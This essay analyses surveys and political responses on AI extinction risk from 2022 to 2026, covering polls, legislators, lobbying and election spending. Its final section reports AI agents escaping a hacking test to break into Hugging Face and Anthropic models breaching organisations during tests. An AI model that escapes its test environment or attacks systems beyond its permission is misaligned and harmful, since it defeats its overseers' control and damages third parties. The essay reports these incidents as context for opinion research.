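When the head of an AI company says that the technology could end humanity, some people take the warning as advertising. They reason that a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, which would appeal to investors. Critics already suspected this of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, and Cal Newport's phrase "doom trolling" expresses a similar suspicion.

People can reasonably discount a warning from someone who may profit from it, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't make the warning false. If a locksmith says that burglaries are rising, the way to check is to look at the burglary figures. The profit motive also can't easily explain warnings from professors with no stake in an AI company, many of whom signed the same statement.

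It is also not obvious that talk of extinction would attract investors. Chow and colleagues point out that an expectation of extinction should lower share prices, since a company has no future profits if its customers are dead. The warning works as marketing only if investors believe that AI will be powerful but ignore the risk of extinction, or assume that the company will solve the problem in time.

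The public may or may not hear warnings this way, but people who distrust AI executives have an extra reason to. Researchers could test this most simply by attributing the same warning at random to a chief executive, a former employee who has given up his shares, or a professor. If they also asked people how much each speaker stood to gain, they could see whether suspicion of the speaker's motive explains any difference in how much people believe the warning.

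### Why a bubble isn't the same as business as usual

A bubble in AI shares means only that investors have paid too much for them. People who bought internet shares at the peak in 2000 lost a lot of money, but the internet still changed how most of the world works and shops. Even so, someone who thinks AI shares are a bubble may conclude that AI itself is mostly hype, and that talk of catastrophe is part of the hype.

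AI shares could even collapse because AI spreads quickly. Björkegren cites two studies which found that open-weight models can cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. If customers switched to the cheaper models, the leading companies could lose most of their expected profits while more people than ever used AI. An investor who foresaw this would be right to call the shares overpriced, but that would not be a sign that AI will change little.

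Still, a crash would be some reason to expect slower progress, because AI companies need outside money for chips and data centres and would find it harder to raise. Someone who expects catastrophe might then push her dates back by several years, but she would have little reason to think that a very capable system, once built, would be any easier to control.

A poll that only covers whether AI is a bubble can't show which of these views people hold. Pollsters would need to ask separately whether the shares are too expensive, whether the technology will change society and whether it could threaten human survival. Even if people who see a bubble were less afraid of extinction, their belief in a bubble might not be the cause, because someone who finds AI unimpressive will tend to give the sceptical answer to all three questions.

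### When an essay gets the blame for a bad day

In early 2026, the firm Citrini Research published a widely discussed AI scenario. The Mercatus Center, introducing its interview with Halperin, calls the essay "famous but flawed". An essay can frighten investors without being right, but a fall in share prices soon after publication would be weak evidence that it had done so, even though commentators often link such falls to alarming texts that people have just read.

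Suppose shares fall noticeably on one trading day in ten, and somebody publishes an alarming essay about AI every week. By chance, about five of those essays a year will come out just before a fall. Journalists trying to explain the fall may then make the essay famous, and they will pass over the other 47.

Andrews and Farboodi's method would help. Researchers would have to list the essays by a rule that doesn't depend on later share price movements, include essays that have been forgotten, and compare movements in the days after each essay with those on randomly chosen days. Linking the essays to public opinion would take a further step, since a poll that found more worry after a market fall wouldn't show whether people were reacting to the fall, the essay, or the news that prompted both. It would help to know how many respondents had heard of the fall or the essay.

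## 2022 to 2026: what policymakers believe and respond to

Claims about whether policymakers expect an AI catastrophe rest mostly on speeches, bills and votes. Speeches are hard to interpret, because a minister who talks about AI also has voters, donors and colleagues in mind. An anonymous survey removes some of that pressure, but there have been few surveys of policymakers, and most have covered regulation or everyday uses of AI.

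### What officials answer in surveys

The clearest sign that officials' views have changed comes from US local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares a 2022 survey of 524 local officials with a 2023 survey of 504, taken after ChatGPT became famous. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. With samples of this size, the margin of error for the change is about 6 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The officials expected AI to bring some benefits, but also more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation.

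However, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI soon. A county commissioner in that position can support regulation without having to write a rule, pay for inspectors or face a company that threatens to leave. Her answer is more like an ordinary citizen's opinion than a prediction of how she would vote.

State legislators vote on AI, but few of them answer surveys about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, less than 2%. The respondents were fairly representative of state legislators, though Republicans were slightly overrepresented. But they were probably more interested in AI policy than those who didn't reply.

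The researchers found broad support for AI rules in both parties. Their case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois suggest that this was because AI wasn't yet a partisan issue. A bill's supporters could frame it around a subject such as insurance pricing and avoid subjects such as policing, where the parties already had fixed positions. Agreement became harder as AI grew more closely tied to those subjects, lobbyists became better organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. A legislator's vote on an AI bill may therefore depend more on what else the bill is about than on what the legislator expects from AI.

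In May 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for the AI network Appraise. *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The topics Appraise listed included jobs, fairness and disinformation, but not extinction. The survey was almost over when the Statement on AI Risk came out on 30 May.

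Surveys in Washington have covered more people but reveal even less about views on catastrophe. In Hawkins's *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides in a separate survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* adds that 37% wanted only federal rules. Aides could give either answer whether they thought AI was harmless or expected it to kill everyone.

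### National security officials and loss of control

One survey asked officials about catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

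That 33% is not a p(doom), because "outside human control" could describe anything from a single program that briefly escapes its test environment to machines that permanently govern humanity. People with different events in mind would give very different numbers. An event of the first kind had happened by the end of July, when companies began to disclose that summer's hacking incidents. Respondents gave much lower probabilities for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, and only one in four put it at 10% or more.

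The researchers found that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure depends as much on the risk people tolerate as on the risk they expect. A colonel who sees a 1% risk and accepts 1% is in the 61%, and so is a diplomat who sees a risk of one in a million and accepts none. The figure is good evidence that many respondents don't think the risk is comfortably low, but it doesn't show how high they think it is.

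The sample probably over-represents people who take the danger seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, found respondents through its professional contacts and their recommendations. It sent 350 invitations, and just under a third of the recipients took part. Choosing more people in the same way would not correct the skew, although the report's foreword suggests that the sample size guards against bias.

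Even this group worried more about misuse than about loss of control. When respondents ranked the threats from advanced AI, 72% put misuse by an adversary in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to machines. They agreed far more on specific rules than on probabilities. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar rule, but left out a senator's proposal to also keep AI out of nuclear targeting. People can support such a rule whether they fear a machine takeover or only ordinary software failures.

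### Do politicians know what voters think?

Politicians who say little about extinction may think voters would find the subject ridiculous, and they may be wrong. Politicians are generally poor judges of public opinion. Researchers compared more than 10,000 of politicians' estimates of public support for various policies with the real figures. The politicians were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens, and they regularly misjudged which side the majority was on.

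People in politics tend to assume that others share their views, as political scientist Alex Furnas discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*. Some researchers have also found that American politicians and their staff think the public is more conservative than it is, though Furnas's own results gave that less support. If people in politics make the same assumption about AI, legislators will think their voters' level of worry is closer to their own than it really is.

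Researchers don't yet seem to have tested how accurately legislators judge their constituents' views on AI risk. They could ask legislators what percentage of their constituents think AI might cause extinction, then ask the constituents. Rethink Priorities asked the American public a similar question in 2023, and people slightly overestimated how many others saw a danger.

A politician may know that AI rules have widespread support and still focus on other issues, because voters may support a law without caring much whether it passes. In an October 2026 poll, fewer than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

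### What speeches and bills prove

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Hansard, 2026). He may believe everything he said, but the speech is also partly evidence of what ControlAI believes. Counting such speeches to measure opinion in Parliament will therefore partly measure how many meetings the campaign has held.

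ControlAI has been very good at getting those meetings. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), the group's small British team started with no contacts in Parliament. After its campaign, the Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft to a cyber security bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out, so an MP risks little by supporting one.

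In 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing AI development until safeguards are in place and banning superintelligence. More than two-thirds of voters agreed with the proposal in a poll, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. It had little chance of passing that year because Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed restrictions. Introducing it made the sponsors' position clear and gave campaigners something to rally behind.

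Sanders has several reasons to want AI development to slow down. After towns and counties voted to restrict data centres in November, he called for a national ban, and many supporters of such a ban are thinking about their electricity bills. His record is strong evidence that he distrusts how companies are building AI, but we can't tell from it how likely he thinks extinction is.

Members of Congress may speak more freely at a small meeting than in a televised hearing. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes one such meeting, where a House subcommittee heard from AI executives and academics. One concern was that a model's moral conclusions might stop the American military from using lethal force, which is almost the opposite of the usual fear about military AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari was worried about the use of AI in the war with Iran, AI's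 energy use and the climate. A count of members worried about AI would not have distinguished between these concerns.

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 Statement, also briefed members of Congress in 2026. Attending the briefing shows that members were interested in the subject, and perhaps that they wanted to appear interested. A researcher would need their private estimates from before and after the briefing to tell whether Hinton changed anyone's mind. Kestin and Soares had such estimates for their Harvard audience.

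### Trump and the September accord

President Trump dismissed the warnings and then signed a document that seems to address them. In mid-September 2026, according to Axios, he rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

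The accord is weak evidence of a change of mind. A president might sign it as a first step against a danger they considered serious, but might also sign it believing the danger was imaginary, to calm the public or persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary. The companies' signatures are equally ambiguous, because a firm that fears strict laws has good reason to sign a mild promise.

Actions that work against a government's other goals are stronger evidence of what its officials believe. When the U.S. government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June, it held back an American company in a race it badly wants American companies to win. Officials must have thought the models were dangerous in some way, though they may have been worried about foreign hackers rather than AI that no one could control.

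### China, growth, jobs and doubtful evidence

An official can believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose slowing it down, most often because of China. Suppose a senator thinks that hurried development has a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe and careful development a 2% chance. She expects Chinese companies to keep hurrying if the United States slows down alone, so the risk would stay at 6% and America would lose its lead. If both countries slowed down, the risk would fall to 2%. She would therefore vote for a treaty but against a national pause, and her vote against the pause would look the same as that of a colleague who puts the risk at zero.

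Her reasoning depends on how close the race is. If American companies were years ahead, most of the risk would come from them, and it would fall if they slowed down on their own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3. A smaller gap makes a pause by one country less effective but increases what both countries could gain from a joint pause.

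In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon chose speed over caution, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues preferred more caution, but many of them have left government, and those still there may have to carry out a policy they wouldn't have chosen.

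Policymakers also commonly cite economic growth as a reason to go slowly on regulation. Rishi Sunak's government promised "a pro-innovation approach" in 2023, and the Trump administration wants light rules so that American companies can lead the world. Jobs are an argument for both sides. A governor may try to attract an AI company for the building work and tax revenue it would bring, then ask for retraining money because its products threaten office jobs.

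Officials also point out, correctly, that the evidence for catastrophe is uncertain. Whether that justifies waiting depends on whether a clear warning would come in time. The foreword to the national security survey says that specialists disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Legislators are badly placed to judge this dispute themselves. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* says Congress relies on industry briefings and visiting fellows, and argues that it needs its own experts.

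### Three stories and a failed moratorium

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the stories people tell about AI's future limit which rules seem reasonable. They compare three manifestos, one for each main story.

| Story | Manifesto | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* | Halt or strictly control development through international agreement, with an "off switch" |
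| Acceleration | The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Keep out of the way of markets and inventors |
| Present harms | The Distributed AI Research Institute's *Research Philosophy* | Hold companies accountable to the people they affect, who may refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev object that all three stories treat the future as more or less fixed, which leaves little room for practical regulation. This objection fits their own examples poorly. A campaigner who demands a halt must think a halt is possible, and the researchers note that the Distributed AI Research Institute doesn't regard AI as inevitable. They also use only one text for each story, so they can show that the stories point towards different laws, but not that the stories affect laws.

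A 2025 proposal allows a rough test of which story policymakers believe. A provision in Trump's spending and tax bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Policymakers who believe the acceleration story would favour the moratorium. Those who believe the present-harms story would oppose it, because states were passing most of the laws against those harms. Those who believe the catastrophe story would also oppose it, unless strict federal rules replaced the state laws.

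The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, the opponents included state legislators, attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The moratorium would have taken power away from these officials, which gave them an obvious reason to object that isn't in any of the three manifestos. The vote therefore doesn't show that 99 senators feared either extinction or biased software.

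The acceleration story helps explain why someone proposed the moratorium, but none of the stories explains why it lost so badly. Jacobson and colleagues' account fits better, because the provision had turned a question about AI into one about states' rights, on which many Republicans disagreed with their president.

### The industry's election money

A month after that vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future calls for a single national framework for AI, which critics see as another way to block state laws. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and has also received industry money. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that OpenAI's president and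 his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. Bores lost in June by about four points. Many observers thought the attacks had helped him by letting him run as the industry's enemy. But the winner had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from another group, so it is hard to tell from the result whether either side's AI money worked.

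The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, although Leading the Future had reported $34 million in cash. The Intercept argues that the industry pulled back once it saw how much people disliked data centres and AI itself. That is plausible, but primaries decide who wins many safe seats, and a group that wants grateful legislators may do better by backing likely winners than by spending on close contests. The networks may also have been saving money for the next fight in Congress.

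Even if the industry retreated because AI was unpopular, legislators have learned less about extinction than about data centres. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties proposing AI measures before the election, as concern grew that developers could lose control of their models. That concern is closer to the catastrophe view, but a rule against AI systems that hack other companies also makes sense to someone who has never considered extinction.

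Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and some of them soon called for AI hearings or restrictions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, expects the White House to resist and the states to act instead. State legislators had already introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, compared with fewer than 150 in the four years to 2022. Most local officials once thought they wouldn't have to make decisions about AI soon, but fewer could safely assume that now.

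## 2025 to August 2026: widespread fear, low priority

Before the warnings of September 2026, American politicians had little electoral reason to talk about extinction from AI. In one poll, about half of adults said AI would probably or possibly destroy humanity, but very few voters named AI as one of their most important issues.

### Worry in the polls

In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". 53% thought it at least "somewhat likely" that AI will destroy humanity, including 20% who chose "very likely". The question set no deadline, so someone who expects this to happen in a thousand years could also choose "very likely". The published answers add up to 100% without any "not sure", so the 53% may also include people who had no real opinion.

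In a separate YouGov survey, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is lower than the 53% for AI alone, even though the question covered any technology. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this question asked about concern rather than likelihood and didn't name AI, and about one in seven people took neither side.

The best evidence about the general mood comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults, and the center's August 2026 topline report adds a second wave of 1,320. Both waves used a probability panel, and 1,241 people took part in both.

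| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change on data centres was larger than chance could easily explain. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and many of the pessimists it surveyed may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a clearer change over a longer period. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

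The AI Policy Institute's numbers are higher but need more careful interpretation. The institute describes itself as an independent research and polling organisation, but it also campaigns for more caution in AI development. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). More were concerned than excited about AI (56% to 18%), and 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of it.

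The full questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows why the 84% is weak evidence of fear. Voters had to agree or disagree with a single statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it, so anyone who wanted Congress to act also had to agree that the risk was serious. Earlier questions had also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

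The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative because they show how much an answer depends on the alternative. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI, but only 21% chose it when the other option was mandatory safety measures. Citing the 63% alone would greatly overstate how many people want AI development to stop.

The two pollsters also found opposite age patterns. Concern in the AI Policy Institute's survey rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. In Annenberg's second wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Older people may worry more about the risks while expecting the country to cope. Careless answers could also contribute, since Pew found them especially common among young people in opt-in samples.

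### AI among the top ten fears

Chapman University has published a list of Americans' fears almost every year since 2014. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the 2026 survey, the research organisation NORC interviewed 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April. About 52% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, making it the third most common fear after corrupt officials (61%) and a world war (58%). AI hurting the economy came seventh, at just under 50%.

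Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, compared these results with the fear of a loved one falling seriously ill. But 51.9% feared AI's effect on politics and 51.8% feared a loved one's serious illness, a difference of about one person in the whole sample. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes that the margin of error is 3.79 points, so the order of the fears ranked third to tenth is uncertain.

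AI entered the top ten partly because Chapman University added new questions about it. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) included one AI fear, that AI would replace people at work, and 49.2% of respondents shared it. In 2026 almost the same share feared that AI would hurt the economy. AI might have made the top ten in 2025 if Chapman had asked about its effects on politics and the economy that year.

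The survey covered in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) had people rate each fear separately, so they could be very afraid of all of them. The results therefore don't rank people's priorities, although the correspondent David Brancaccio called them "like a priority list". The AI fears he listed were about politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships, not extinction. The results show that AI worried many people in the spring of 2026, but not that those people expected it to kill them.

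### Who thinks of AI unprompted?

All these pollsters mentioned AI in their questions. The Existential Risk Observatory, which hopes greater awareness will lead to regulation, instead asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts people as "aware" if AI is anywhere on their list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.

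Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

Each result comes from about 300 English-speaking American adults on Prolific. Even with random samples of that size, the margin of error for the change from 24% to 34% would be about 7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though it could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%. People who regularly take online surveys may hear more about AI than other adults, so 34% isn't a reliable estimate for the country. The Observatory says the number isn't very meaningful on its own, partly because some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously.

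The Observatory's term "aware" can also mislead. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible might still list an asteroid, a supervolcano and AI as possible causes, and would be counted as aware. Someone who is very frightened of AI would be counted as unaware if they thought nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change were more likely causes. The series is better evidence of how readily people connect AI with extinction than of how many expect it.

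That connection seems to have spread faster in 2026. The share grew by about half a percentage point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by more than a point a month after that, which is about as fast as it grew in the months after ChatGPT came out. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and that summer's news about rogue AI caused the speedup. There was no survey between December and the summer, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came before the July hacking incidents.

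### Believing it without voting on it

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, before those incidents, about both their beliefs on AI and their priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

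These three figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought AI likely to end humanity, 7.4% (2 / 27) called it a top issue, compared with 5.5% (4 / 73) of other voters, a difference of only about 2 percentage points.

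Rounding makes that difference uncertain. If the 27% was really 26.5% and the 25% was really 25.5%, only 1% of voters did both, and believers named AI less often than everyone else (3.8% compared with at least 6.1%). If the figures were really 27.5% and 24.5%, 3% did both, and believers named AI more than twice as often (10.9% compared with at most 4.8%). Sampling error adds roughly another 2 points either way. However the figures were rounded, about nine in ten believers in the sample left AI out of their top two.

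This doesn't show that voters "don't care", as the headline claims, because a voter who ranks AI third gives the same answer as one who never thinks about it. Still, AI ranked low on most lists of issues. In early 2026 it was 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research (2026), although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Gallup's list of national worries is weaker evidence. Gallup chose the 16 worries in its March 2026 survey and did not include AI, so respondents couldn't have picked it however frightened they were. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) nonetheless treats AI's absence from the list as a sign that Americans don't raise the subject.

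### Five explanations for the gap

Some people may say that extinction is likely without believing it. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% said both. In addition, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. These answers could be sincere if people take "somewhat likely" to mean only "possible", but a possibility is a much weaker reason to change a vote.

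People's opinions about AI are at least partly stable, however. Annenberg compared each person's answers four months apart and found a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their reports of how often they used AI were about as stable (0.66). Researchers could also ask the same people the extinction question twice. If those who called extinction "very likely" both times still rarely named AI as a top issue, a lack of conviction could not explain the gap.

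A second possibility is that people believe in the danger but expect it much later. Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll fits this, because far fewer people thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years than within 50. Suppose a voter sees a 30% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years. The chance during a two-year term of Congress is then about 0.8%, which may seem less urgent than this month's rent. She would still have reason to vote on AI now if laws take decades to work, or if it will be too late to pass them later.

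Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs also argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Several results fit this. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 47% expected AI to be mostly negative for humanity, but only 32% expected it to be mostly negative for themselves. In October 2025, 49% of 2,519 adults called AI very or extremely risky for society, while 35% called it that for the average American (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). The Annenberg answer that changed most in 2026 was about building in people's own area.

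These results are about how close the harm feels, though, which can differ from when it will happen. In the one experiment that varied the date, Menon and Zhang found that forecasting earlier job losses didn't increase support for any policy, which counts against a simple version of the explanation. For extinction, pollsters could ask people who expect it when they think it will happen. If those who expected it within ten years were no more likely to prioritise AI than those who expected it after 2075, distance would not explain the low priority.

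People might also leave AI off their list of priorities because they feel helpless. A retired teacher may think that extinction is likely and that nothing Congress does will prevent it, so she votes on hospital funding instead. In a study of beliefs about the end of the world, Billet and his colleagues found that people who felt more control over the end were more willing to support extreme measures against global risks, which offers some indirect support for this explanation.

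On the other hand, the 68% who told Annenberg that the government had done too little presumably thought it could do more. They may doubt that it will. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 64% of people had an unfavourable opinion of Congress. A pollster could ask people who believe in the risk whether a law could greatly reduce it and whether their own vote could help pass such a law. If those who answered yes to both questions ignored AI as often as those who answered no, helplessness would be a poor explanation.

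In Rethink Priorities' poll, people slightly overestimated how many others saw a danger. That makes it less likely that other people's calm is reassuring them, as it did in the smoke-filled room. A voter who sees his neighbours planning holidays and his employer buying chatbots may decide that his own fear is exaggerated, but only if he underestimates how worried they are.

The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. So most didn't expect the country to stay calm about AI, although they may have thought it was calm in June 2026. An experiment could tell a random half of participants how many others are worried, then ask everyone to rank the issues. If people who had underestimated that number still ranked AI no higher after learning it, that would count against this explanation.

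The best-documented explanation is that living costs are more pressing. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71% were concerned about affording groceries, including 38% who were very concerned. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found in August that 96% of young people were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities. Because the list has only two places, someone behind on rent may leave AI off it even if AI frightens them. If high prices are the main reason, believers without money worries should name AI more often than believers who struggle to pay their bills.

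High prices also can't easily explain why believers and other voters gave AI such similar priority, because worries about rent and groceries could push AI down everyone's list. If believing in extinction made AI matter much more to people, believers should still have named it several times as often as everyone else, even if both groups rarely did. The Argument's figures suggest they named it only about 1.3 times as often, though with rounding the ratio could be as high as about three. The magazine could settle much of this by publishing the unrounded figures and comparing believers with other voters who have similar incomes.

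## September to November 2026: opinion after the hacking incidents and the calls to slow down

In The Argument's poll, about nine in ten believers in extinction from AI left AI out of their top two issues. That poll came before the summer's hacking incidents and the warnings that followed in September 2026. By mid-October, at least six pollsters had surveyed Americans about AI again. Voters could act on their opinions in the midterm elections on 3 November.

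### What people had heard

- 11 to 13 July: AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates its discovery that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July. METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported. According to Reuters, it disclosed a further hacking incident in September.
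- Early September: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI companies to coordinate the speed of their progress and let outside evaluators in. The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, backed him.

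President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Most people seem to have noticed the argument. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies wanted a slowdown, though people often overstate how closely they follow the news.

### 63%, 73% or 33%?

Three poll results from the following weeks seem to conflict. In a poll for Politico, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about human survival. But in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

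| | Politico | Quinnipiac | ABC/Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13–15 September | 24–27 September | 9–13 October |
| Sample | 2,064 adults online | 1,202 adults | 2,545 adults from a probability panel |
| Subject of the question | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Size of the risk of human extinction as AI grows |
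| Strong answers | 17% almost certain, 20% significant | 38% very concerned | 33% high |
| Milder answers in the headline figure | 26% moderate | 35% somewhat concerned | None |

The Politico breakdown comes from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The British pollster Public First ran the survey.

The results differ much less if we count only the strong answers, which come to 37%, 38% and 33%. The ABC poll also seems to have had a middle option. When it asked whether AI would make people more productive, 20% saw a big chance and 38% saw little or no chance, which leaves about 42% in between. If the questions about risks worked the same way, the 33% leaves out people who saw a moderate risk of extinction.

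The three strong figures are close partly by luck, because Quinnipiac asked about a feeling and the other two polls asked about the size of a risk. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone could tell Politico that the risk is moderate, Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, and ABC that the risk isn't high. Quinnipiac's wording also made it easy to say yes, because a person only had to be "somewhat" concerned that a future system "could potentially" threaten survival, which is much weaker than expecting extinction.

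The ABC poll is the best of the three for judging how common strong fear is, because Ipsos drew its panel at random. Extinction was the only one of the poll's five risks that a majority didn't call high. About 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of widespread job losses, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater inequality.

Even the 33% may include people who were mainly expressing dislike of AI. Only 34% of the same sample saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, which is oddly low for something many people already use to write emails and plan meals. The affect heuristic would explain both answers.

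Even after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company without orders, more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but more worried about misuse.

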